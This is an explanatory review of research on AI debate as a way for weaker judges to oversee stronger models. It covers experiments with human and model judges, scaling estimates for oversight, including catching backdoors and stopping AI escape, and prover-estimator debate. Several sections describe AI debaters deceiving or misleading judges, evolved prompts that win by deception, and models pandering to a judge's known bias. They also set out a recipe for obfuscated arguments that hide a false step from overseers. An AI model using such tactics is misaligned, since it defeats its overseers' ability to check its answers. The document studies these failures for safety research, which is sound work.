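The human test used only 47 questions per judge, so many of the 953 judgments are about the same stories. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate still beat consultancy with every model judge.

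Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when debaters become more persuasive. They generated several versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story selected the one it predicted would be most convincing. They then ranked 20 debaters in a tournament using Elo ratings, as in chess. Every debater defended both right and wrong answers, so a debater could not earn a high overall rating just by having the easier side.

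Let *A* be the difference between a debater's rating when it has the right answer and its rating when it has the wrong one. If two copies of that debater argue with each other, the rating formula predicts that

probability that the right answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*A*/400)).

The right answer wins 50% of the time when *A* = 0, 64% when *A* = 100, and 76% when *A* = 200. Khan and colleagues found that *A* was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings, and that judges were more accurate when copies of those debaters argued. But selecting more persuasive arguments for consultants helped those with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, and judges became less accurate.

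This directly supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least on these stories. But choosing the best of up to 32 arguments puts much less pressure on a debater than training it to win would. The models also tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer. Using tempting wrong answers and revised prompts reduced this, but some of the advantage of arguing for the truth may still come from the models' earlier training to be honest.

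### What the quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues ran the experiment with arguments alone, with verified quotations alone, and with both. The model judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Letting the debaters explain their quotations gave the side with the wrong answer more room to mislead. Khan and colleagues still used arguments and quotations together in their main experiment, because that is closer to how people use language models. Parrish and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with human judges, who did best with extracts and no arguments.

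Rebuttal seems to have added little for model judges, which were most accurate after one or two rounds. In the opening round, the debaters write at the same time and cannot answer each other, so most of the benefit may come from seeing the best evidence for each side. Competition still matters because it gives each debater a reason to look for the line in the text that hurts its opponent's case. Human judges were equally accurate whether they read a finished debate or could ask questions during it.

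Rebuttal may matter more when skilled people debate. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters quoted less per round than consultants, yet judges learned more from each round of debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim becomes credible when an informed opponent had the chance to refute it and did not.

Khan and colleagues labelled each quotation as verified or unverified and told the model judges to trust only the verified ones, but the judges sometimes accepted unverified ones.

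### How much of the gain comes from the choice of baseline

Both experiments compare debate with a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Let *c* be the share of sessions in which the consultant defends the right answer, *h* the judge's accuracy in those sessions, and *d* the judge's accuracy in the rest. Then

accuracy = *c* × *h* + (1 − *c*) × *d*.

In the 2023 experiment, human judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer (*d*). Being right 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer (*h*) would give their overall accuracy of 74%. If the consultant instead chose which answer to defend and was right 90% of the time, judges who were just as suspicious as before would be right 85% of the time, and judges who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. Both figures are higher than the 84% that judges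 reached with debate.

An ordinary chatbot usually chooses its own answer, so the ten-point gain doesn't mean that debate would beat one by ten points. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives this caveat when it reports debate's advantage, and points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also says consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, even though it found that debate beat consultancy on every task it tried.

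Michael and colleagues assigned consultants right and wrong answers equally often because they designed consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback. Assigning wrong answers deliberately lets researchers study convincing falsehoods without waiting for a model to learn to produce them. The even split also means that the judge starts both debate and consultancy with no idea which answer is more likely to be correct.

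In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the consultant choose its side and training it to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to argue for, even a model inclined to mislead gets more reward by choosing the right answer. Roger argued that this could sometimes work better than debate. If judges rate arguments for the right answer 6 out of 10 on average and arguments for the wrong answer 5, but individual ratings vary unpredictably by several points, the wrong side will win many debates by luck. A consultant that has to choose before it knows the rating does best by always choosing the right answer. Roger gave a 70% chance that a consultant trained this way would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

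The example assumes that an argument is equally convincing whether or not the judge sees the opposing argument beside it. A commenter objected that a judge who saw them separately might accept a plausible proof that √3 is rational and an equally plausible proof that it is irrational, but would have to compare them in a debate. A researcher who worked on the consultancy experiments replied that debate could also let a model choose its answer, and that this would be the fair comparison. He said they wanted to measure how much useful information the judge gets from each method, which is harder to see if the judge can score 90% just by trusting the consultant.

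More recent experiments use baselines that separate the possible sources of the gain. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses double consultancy, in which the judge sees answers from two consultants who have not responded to each other. If debate beats this baseline, the exchange itself must have helped. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in the study that introduced it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) instead runs each question once for each side and measures how much better a model scores when it argues for the truth. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a model first produces its own answer, and some versions leave out the later speeches to show what those speeches add.

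### Extensions since 2024

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, also used QuALITY, but with a different family of models, Qwen 2.5. They evolved the prompts that told the models how to argue and left the models themselves unchanged. The starting prompts ranged from "You use logical deduction to win debates" to "You invent data". In each generation, they had the prompts compete, discarded the weaker half, and used a language model to write variations on the rest. One version of the experiment favoured prompts that won debates, while another favoured pairs of prompts that helped the judge find the right answer.

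As in the 2024 experiment, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges. In a test with the smallest model and 10 questions, the correlation between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy was 0.892. But the test included a group of prompts that the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which makes a strong correlation more likely. Prompts selected for persuasion also usually lost less accuracy on new questions than those selected for truth, although several comparisons used only three to ten questions.

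In the run that Reedi and colleagues describe in most detail, prompts based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but prompts based on deception overtook them in the last two. They warn against selecting for persuasion alone because it can encourage deceptive strategies. The average relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy can therefore hide a strategy that wins by misleading the judge.

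In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no text that the judges couldn't see, and relied instead on the debating model being more capable than the judges. They argue that this captures a broader advantage, including skill at persuasion.

### How far the results generalise

When Khan and colleagues announced their results, one reader objected that the abstract claimed too much by saying that debate consistently helps people and models answer questions. The experiments covered only one dataset and one kind of gap between debaters and judges, in which the debaters knew more but were otherwise similar. Khan and colleagues agreed to add caveats, and in the published abstract they name the dataset, QuALITY, and say that the judges lack information but are otherwise as capable as the debaters. Another reader wanted the title to say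 that more persuasive debaters "led" to more truthful answers in these experiments, because "leads" sounds like a general law.

Khan and colleagues write in their discussion that future models may reason better than their judges as well as know more, and that debate may not work with deceptive models. They limit their results to debates with verified evidence, and note that a dispute over a scientific question could require much more evidence than a short story contains. Michael and colleagues add that their judges began with no strong opinion, and that a dishonest debater might have a winning strategy that none of their participants discovered.

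The debaters in these experiments withheld evidence because the researchers had told them to defend a particular answer. None had learned to conceal what it knew, and the debater assigned the right answer always tried to reveal the evidence for it. A model that had learned to conceal something might conceal it on either side of a debate, especially if both debaters were copies of that model.

A separate study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that training on human feedback made models better at misleading people about QuALITY questions. But *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* argues that bugs in the study's experiments threaten that conclusion, though it gives only partial evidence that fixing them would overturn the result.

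The hidden information was also unusually easy to reveal, because it was a passage in plain English that a debater could copy and software could verify. Khan and colleagues point out that facts a model has absorbed in training may have no source it can cite. In a long enough debate about a story, the debaters could also quote all of it, giving the judge the same information they had. Quoting everything would not help the drone operator in Friedl and colleagues' example, who already receives all of the scanner's data but cannot interpret it.

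## Experiments in which the debaters are more capable than the judge

Debate faces a harder test when the judge sees the same question and material as the debaters but is worse at working out the answer. When the debaters' advantage is access to a hidden story, the judge can read the lines they quote, and software can verify the quotations. But if two models disagree about the product of a chemical reaction, a judge who has never studied chemistry can read every step of both arguments and still not know which one contains the mistake, and no software can verify the steps in the same way. This gap in ability is closer than a gap in access to the problem that scalable oversight has to solve.

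The judge may also already have an opinion about the answer. People know little about a story they haven't read, but many know something about chemistry or aviation. Researchers therefore compare debate with direct question-answering, in which the judge answers without help. Debate can do worse than this if the debaters persuade judges to abandon right answers.

### Debate compared with no help

Zachary Kenton and colleagues made this comparison in 2024, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used language models for every role, with judges weaker than the debaters. In some tasks, only the debaters could see the text containing the answer, while in others the judge had all the information the debaters had.

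When the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, judges did better after a debate than when they answered directly. Without a hidden text, the results of this comparison were mixed, though judges still did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. Debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge, because consultancy can leave a judge worse off than no help at all. For example, a judge might be right 70% of the time alone, 60% after consultancy and 65% after debate.

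Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to argue for, so the consultant no longer had to defend a wrong answer. Judges then accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy, so having an opponent still gave them some protection.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also notes that in these results, where nothing was hidden, debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate may therefore work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, because an equally capable judge has little to learn from them and a far weaker one may not be able to follow them. Kenton and colleagues suggested that results may also be weak because developers train models to answer questions directly, and judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them.

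### How the result depends on the size of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure what happens as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows. Thirteen language models took turns as debaters and judges, on 20 questions from each of four datasets. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. They then used the debate results to give each model two more Elo ratings, one for judging and one for debating.

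On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common falsehoods, more capable models were better judges but had about the same ratings as debaters. Engels and colleagues had expected this from a contest between two debaters, and they call it promising because a model that specialises in oversight might cope with extremely persuasive debaters. Two of the other three datasets gave similar results, but on BoolQ the judges' ratings were mostly flat too.

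They then used the fitted lines to estimate the success of a process in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps with a 90% chance each have an 81% chance together. For a total gap of 400 Elo points and the best number of steps, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. At that gap, the Elo formula gives the stronger model a 91% chance of winning a direct comparison.

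The same calculation gives 13.5% for finding the secret killer in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting a backdoor in computer code and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario. These figures generally fall as the gap widens, while the estimate for debate levels off at about 50%.

Debate looks much better than the other three games mainly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time, while a random player almost never wins the others. The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points above guessing. It is also an extrapolation, since the strongest and weakest models in the debates were only 274 points apart. A more direct finding is that the judge's ability mattered more than the debaters' did.

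### The same debates before people and models

The judges in these experiments were all models. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported an experiment with 507 human judges as well as models. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments, with ten narrower questions about each. In a debate about supersonic aircraft, for example, one debater argued that the United States constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other argued that the country had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

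Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the assigned sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The people were not experts in these subjects.

The experiment had a between-subjects design. Each participant read one debate or questioned one consultant, so nothing they learned from one debate could influence their verdict on another. They chose between the two claims before and afterwards, stating their confidence each time. The researchers also asked about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal.

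Of the 92 people who judged the claims they had just seen debated, 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. Nineteen switched from the wrong claim to the right one, and four switched the other way. In consultancy, 41 of 80 people were right beforehand and 39 afterwards, because 16 corrected themselves and 18 abandoned a right answer. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than in debate.

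The direction of these changes is better evidence for debate than the final score. The debate group happened to start lower, at 41%, and finished at 58%, which is not far above chance. Random guessing would get at least 53 of 92 answers right about 9% of the time. But debate corrected 35% of the people who started out wrong and misled only 11% of those who started out right. In consultancy, the corresponding rates were 41% and 44%, about what we would expect if the exchange had changed people's answers at random.

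Another group read the debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic, and 58% were right. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak because the result was not significantly better than chance.

Verdicts were more reliable when the judge was confident. Among all the participants who judged a debate in this way or later discussed it in groups, 61% were right after the debate. Among those who put their confidence at 75 or higher, 74% were right.

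The models judged the same kinds of debate in two conditions. In one, they relied on their existing knowledge. In the other, their instructions gave them a general belief about the topic, and this belief was true half of the time. The table shows accuracy before and after debate, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

| Judge | Own knowledge | Belief supplied in instructions |
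|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6%* | not applicable |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4%* | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1%* |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9%* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Among the smaller models, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it relied on its own knowledge. In the same condition, Claude Sonnet 4 became significantly less accurate after consultancy, and its accuracy dropped almost as much after debate.

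The paper's title overstates these results. Three of the ten model results in the table show a significant improvement, and none shows a significant decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o made their gains in the condition most like the human one, where judges started near 50%, but no model matched the 16-point gain that people made.

### Juries of several judges

A vote among several judges can be more reliable than a single verdict. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

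3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each of three judges is right with probability *p* = 0.6, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time. With *p* = 0.4, it is right only about 35% of the time, so voting also amplifies error when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. These figures don't hold if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

In the human experiment, majority votes of three-person juries were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65%. The researchers formed these juries after the fact by grouping people who had read the same debate and judged it alone, so the results show what counting votes can add to individual judgments.

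Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In groups of people who talked to each other, accuracy was 63% after the debate and 62% after the discussion. When people instead discussed the debate with two language models, their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could easily be due to chance.

Discussion within a panel of models can do harm. The researchers put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and gave two of them one belief and the third the opposite. Requiring the panel to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Even without that requirement, judges in the minority were about three times as likely to change their answer as judges in the majority. Minority judges changed their answer 26% of the time when they were right, but only 18% when they were wrong.

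Adding more copies of the same model did not help, as one would expect if the copies shared the same errors. Mixed panels of seven judges improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. The researchers varied both the underlying models and the demographic characters the judges played, so they could not tell which made the difference.

### Models as substitutes for human judges

Most debate experiments use models as judges because people are slow and expensive. The October 2026 results show several ways in which this can mislead. One is that a model may already know the answer. Let *b* be the share of judges who are right before the debate, *c* the share of wrong judges it corrects, and *m* the share of right judges it misleads. Then

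accuracy after debate = *b* − *b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *c*.

For the human judges, *c* was about 0.35 and *m* about 0.11, which raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%. Judges who changed their minds at the same rates but started at 85% would have ended at 81%. At those rates, debate helps only judges who start below about 77%. A well-informed model's accuracy can therefore fall even if the model handles arguments as well as people do. GPT-5.2 started at 85% and still improved, so a decline is not inevitable.

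This also helps explain why model judges gained so much in the experiments with hidden stories. The judges could not have known the answers in advance, and debate gave them information they lacked. In the October 2026 study, by contrast, the facts were probably in the models' training data.

Assigning a model a false belief removes this head start but makes it hard to tell why the model keeps that belief. The models had instructions to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps its false belief may therefore be failing to follow the argument, or it may be following its instructions. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a false belief, debate reduced its accuracy from 13% to 8%, whereas consultancy raised it from 11% to 21%. These results don't show how a person with a sincere but mistaken belief would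 react.

The conclusion can also depend on which model is tested. A team would report that debate helps if it tested only GPT-5.2 on its own knowledge, but that debate does serious damage if it tested only Gemma 3 4B. An experiment with model judges is more informative if it uses several of them and records their answers before the debate, but only human judges can show whether the result applies to people. Where developers plan to let models judge debates in practice, the results for model judges matter even if they don't apply to people, and these results give little reason for confidence.

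### Whether belief helps a debater win

Debate brings out what a model knows only if knowing it helps the model win. Researchers usually label one side as right and treat the other as lying, but a debater may sincerely believe the wrong answer. If it is also well informed, it may argue as convincingly as its opponent.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether a model's beliefs affect how persuasively it debates. They collected 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions with no agreed answer, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models each question five times, then asked again in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer. The models then argued both sides of these questions before a weaker judge, Claude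 3.5 Haiku.

All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed, and the same happened in consultancy. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

But the judge may simply have agreed with the debaters' beliefs. For a given question, it chose the same side in 78% to 86% of its verdicts on average, across different pairs of debaters and both orders of speaking. The four debating models also shared some priorities, such as putting obedience to the law above keeping a promise. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the same priorities, debaters would win more often on the side they believed even if belief didn't improve their arguments.

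A second test fits this explanation. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had made for and against its own belief, without knowing which was which. It usually preferred the arguments against the belief and rated them as clearer, more relevant and offering more evidence, so the advantage of belief in the debates did not come from arguments that seemed better. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may lead to more elaborate arguments, as it can when people lie.

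The models also gave up their own views readily when they could choose a side. Before some debates, they read a description of the judge that suggested the judge would disagree with them. A model that put duty above revenge, for instance, might read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models then switched sides much more often than without a description. This is a problem for open debate, where the chosen side is supposed to show what the model thinks, because a debater that knows the judge's prejudices may choose the answer the judge wants to hear.

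When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models, probably because its opponent could not reply to its last statement. This advantage could hide a small effect of belief.

The questions had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether judges would have found the truth. It also measured the models' beliefs by the consistency of their answers, a method Carro and colleagues call relatively weak. A model's consistent answers about a moral dilemma may be a poor guide to how it would argue about a fact it knows and has a reason to hide.

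### Experts who disagree without being told to

Two models can also disagree because each has reached its own answer. Neither then has to defend a claim it rejects, and they might do better to look for the mistake together. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, which Yuyang Jiang and colleagues published in July 2026, compares debate with a procedure built on this idea. The procedure borrows from human mediation, where a mediator helps two parties settle a dispute instead of ruling on it.

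Both experts first answer the question independently. Each then reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. After reconsidering how likely each answer is to be right, the expert either keeps its own or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, both experts have to defend their first answers throughout.

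Jiang and colleagues used difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, and two pairs of experts. They kept only the 620 cases in which exactly one expert was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, and the table shows their average accuracy under each method.

| Experts | Judge alone | Stronger expert alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
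| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 19.6% | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and dataset. Debate also did worse than double consultancy, which involves no exchange, so the arguing seems to have made these weak judges less accurate. One would expect the difficulty of lying to help little here, because the expert with the wrong answer had reached it independently and had no better answer to hide.

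On the selected questions, one of the two experts was always right, so a judge who picked between them at random would score 50%, about the same as with debate. A judge who always trusted the stronger expert would score 64.6%, more than the average for disagreement resolution. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, always trusting Claude would have been clearly better than either kind of discussion.

Jiang and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by discarding cases until each expert in a pair was right about half of the time. A judge who always trusted the same expert would then score about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged 59% over the 12 combinations and debate averaged 42%, so disagreement resolution's lead over debate does not depend on one expert being stronger.

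But the balanced questions still exclude every case in which both experts were wrong. A supervisor without the answer key could not remove those cases, and neither method would be likely to correct them, because the experts could only keep their own answer or take the other's. The figures also leave out questions that both experts got right from the start, so they describe performance on one kind of dispute rather than accuracy on graduate-level questions in general.

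The judge did very little in the cooperative version. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases on every dataset, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. When the experts agreed on a wrong answer, it usually went unchallenged. On the hardest dataset, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were wrong more often than right.

The experts' stated confidence did not give much warning of their errors either. Jiang and colleagues counted "high" confidence as a probability of 0.75 and scored experts by the squared difference between their confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A highly confident wrong answer therefore scores 0.75² ≈ 0.56. When experts kept or adopted a wrong answer, their average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.55, so they were often highly confident.

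The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate also depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judge on each dataset did on average 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution. Stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate, perhaps because they could learn from the conflict between the two arguments.

The procedure assumes that both experts are trying to find the right answer, and Jiang and colleagues say it would be as vulnerable as debate to a dishonest model. It may be more vulnerable to a model that conceals what it knows. In debate, an opponent is rewarded for exposing the concealed fact, but in this procedure the dispute ends as soon as the other expert concedes, and the judge almost always accepts the result.

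## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find, and protocols designed against them

A debater can expose an opponent's error only after finding it. In debates about a story, the debater with the right answer can usually quote the line that refutes the other side. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described false arguments about physics problems that gave the opponent nothing as definite to point to.

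Researchers had hoped that debate would favour the right answer whenever a model could find it, even if the full argument was far too long for a person to read. To test this, they had people debate under structured rules that narrowed the dispute to one part of an argument each round. The judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were attentive but unlikely to solve the problem themselves.

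The rules stopped dishonest debaters from dodging questions. But a dishonest debater could still make an obfuscated argument, which is a long and precise argument whose flaw the honest debater can't find. Every step seemed plausible, but a few were false. The honest debater had solved the problem another way and knew that the conclusion was wrong, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the faulty one.

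### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defends both statements in the same way. The claim has to be strong enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps to prove the answer.

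The recipe works exactly in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that neither side can settle, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second claim is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So exactly one claim is false, but neither side can tell which. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, and the false one always produces exactly one false part. Ten rounds give 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

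A more familiar example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. A debater who insists that it is prime could divide the numbers up to its square root into ranges and claim that each range contains no factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but identifying it would mean starting to factor the number.

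Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is hard, so a failure to find one proves little. They saw nothing similar that the honest debater could point out in their physics arguments, and they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

They relied largely on their own judgment that the flaws were hard to find, and had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts. Barnes has since become less sure how general the problem is. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), she wrote that the recipe might not work for arbitrary claims, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have won with better tactics, such as relying more on independent lines of evidence.

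### One false step in 1,000

Suppose an argument depends on every one of its 1,000 plausible steps, and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but doesn't know which step to attack. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error.

The judge could check more steps. The table assumes that the judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that every step is right and a 50% chance that exactly one is wrong, and then finds no error.

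| Steps checked | Chance of finding no error if one step is false | Judge's confidence that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 50.3% |
| 100 | 90% | 52.6% |
| 500 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 900 | 10% | 90.9% |

The judge has to check most of the argument to learn much, and debate was supposed to make that unnecessary.

A simpler rule, rejecting every long argument that an opponent disputes, would prevent debate from settling questions that have no short argument. An honest debater may also need 1,000 steps, and a dishonest opponent can then reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but that they can't find it. The judge hears the same two speeches whichever debater is honest, so under this rule a dishonest debater could defeat any long argument with that reply.

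Honest arguments often become long because experts reason with concepts and instincts that a lay judge doesn't share, so they have to justify these or do without them. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Even 99% would not be enough for a very long argument. If each of 1,000 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole argument is right is below one in 20,000. At 99.99% per step, it is about 90%.

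### Why cross-examination and other repairs were not enough

Cross-examination lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent, which prevents the opponent from later changing the meaning of a vague word. But a debater with an obfuscated argument doesn't need to be vague. It can commit to every detail in advance so that all its copies give the same answers, and the honest debater still has to know which detail to ask about.

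One of Barnes and Christiano's earlier fixes for other tricks let debaters dispute whether a set of individually true claims supported the answer. This exposes a misleading implication, but it doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, whose steps would support the conclusion if they were all true.

They also changed the scoring to deal with overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes makes 98% the better answer on average. But with an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater is penalised only when someone happens to check the false step, which may be once in 1,000 debates.

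The classical result that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computation, who could always find the false step in an argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA. These are roughly the problems for which one model can write out a complete proof that a judge with access to random numbers can check quickly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later introduced doubly-efficient debate, which works within this limit by requiring the whole argument in writing.

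### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep the efficiency of splitting a claim without making the honest side find the error. Their prover makes the argument, and their estimator only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
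2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims, using an agreed rule that turns their answers into an answer to the claim.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including any dependence between them.
4. A trusted random draw picks answers to the subclaims according to these probabilities, and the rule turns them into a result for the claim. Comparing this result with the estimator's earlier probability tests whether the estimator is consistent.
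5. The prover chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the process repeats from the second step. At the end, a person judges the last claim directly.

In each round, the prover receives

weight × *s* × (result − *p*),

where *p* is the estimator's probability, the result is 1 for true and 0 for false, and *s* is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The weight increases from round to round, so being right at the end outweighs earlier losses. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a draw from the estimator's first probability.

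Suppose the prover defends the false conclusion with 1,000 steps. It splits them into ten groups of 100, then splits each group into ten sets of ten, and each set into single steps. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false and gives it a 0% probability of being correct. It gives each group of 100 a 90% probability and reports that exactly one contains the error. When the prover picks a group, the estimator gives each set of ten steps in it 99%, and then each single step 99.9%.

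The prover says that 99.9% is too low. The person finds the step true 999 times in 1,000, and the prover gains 0.001. The other time, it loses 0.999. Before weighting, its average gain is

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

It gains nothing on average in the earlier rounds either, because the estimator's probabilities are consistent with one another. The estimator keeps the lie from being rewarded without finding the error, by giving probabilities that accurately reflect its own uncertainty.

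### Why the argument has to be stable

The same probabilities are also a problem when the conclusion is true. A dishonest estimator can again give the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step 99.9%. An honest prover that knows every step is true will say "too low" and gain 0.001 at the end. The estimator can therefore deny a true conclusion with almost no penalty by slightly underestimating the probability of each of many steps.

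Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the claim. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, however the errors are arranged,

probability that the claim's answer is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*.

A smaller *ρ* means a more stable argument. Suppose an argument claims that most of 60 studies find a drug effective, and 40 of them do. At least 10 of those 40, a quarter, would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 10 or more are wrong can't exceed 4%, even if their errors are correlated, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps to be right has a *ρ* of 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of error in each step can make its conclusion certain to be wrong.

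To deny the majority outright, an estimator would have to treat at least 10 of the 40 studies as wrong in every case, so the probabilities it gave them would average at most 75%. The prover could pick one of the studies the estimator underrated most and gain at least 0.25 when the person confirmed it, compared with 0.001 for the long chain.

### The guarantee and its limits

Let *d* be the number of times the prover splits a claim. If the argument is *ρ*-stable and the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least

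1 ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1)

on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. Against any fixed prover, there is also an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) ÷ *ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where *η* is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. With *ρ* = 4 and five splits, a prover that is always right can expect at least 1/4,096. One that is right half of the time gets at most 1/8,192 plus *η*. The difference is small, but it is much larger than it would be for an argument that depends on every step.

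The estimator can keep a prover from gaining by lying even when the prover's argument is unstable. But an honest prover that knows the right answer and has no stable argument for it may get no more reward than a liar would. Barnes pointed out that her original problem was how to tell such honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones, and she doesn't think this protocol solves the examples she gave in 2020.

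Nobody yet knows how many true conclusions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a stable argument exists when there are enough independent pieces of evidence for the basic claims, but they later corrected an error in their definition of stability. Even if the result holds under the new definition, a judge would need to recognise which pieces of evidence are independent. Ten studies that all used the same faulty data, for example, are not independent.

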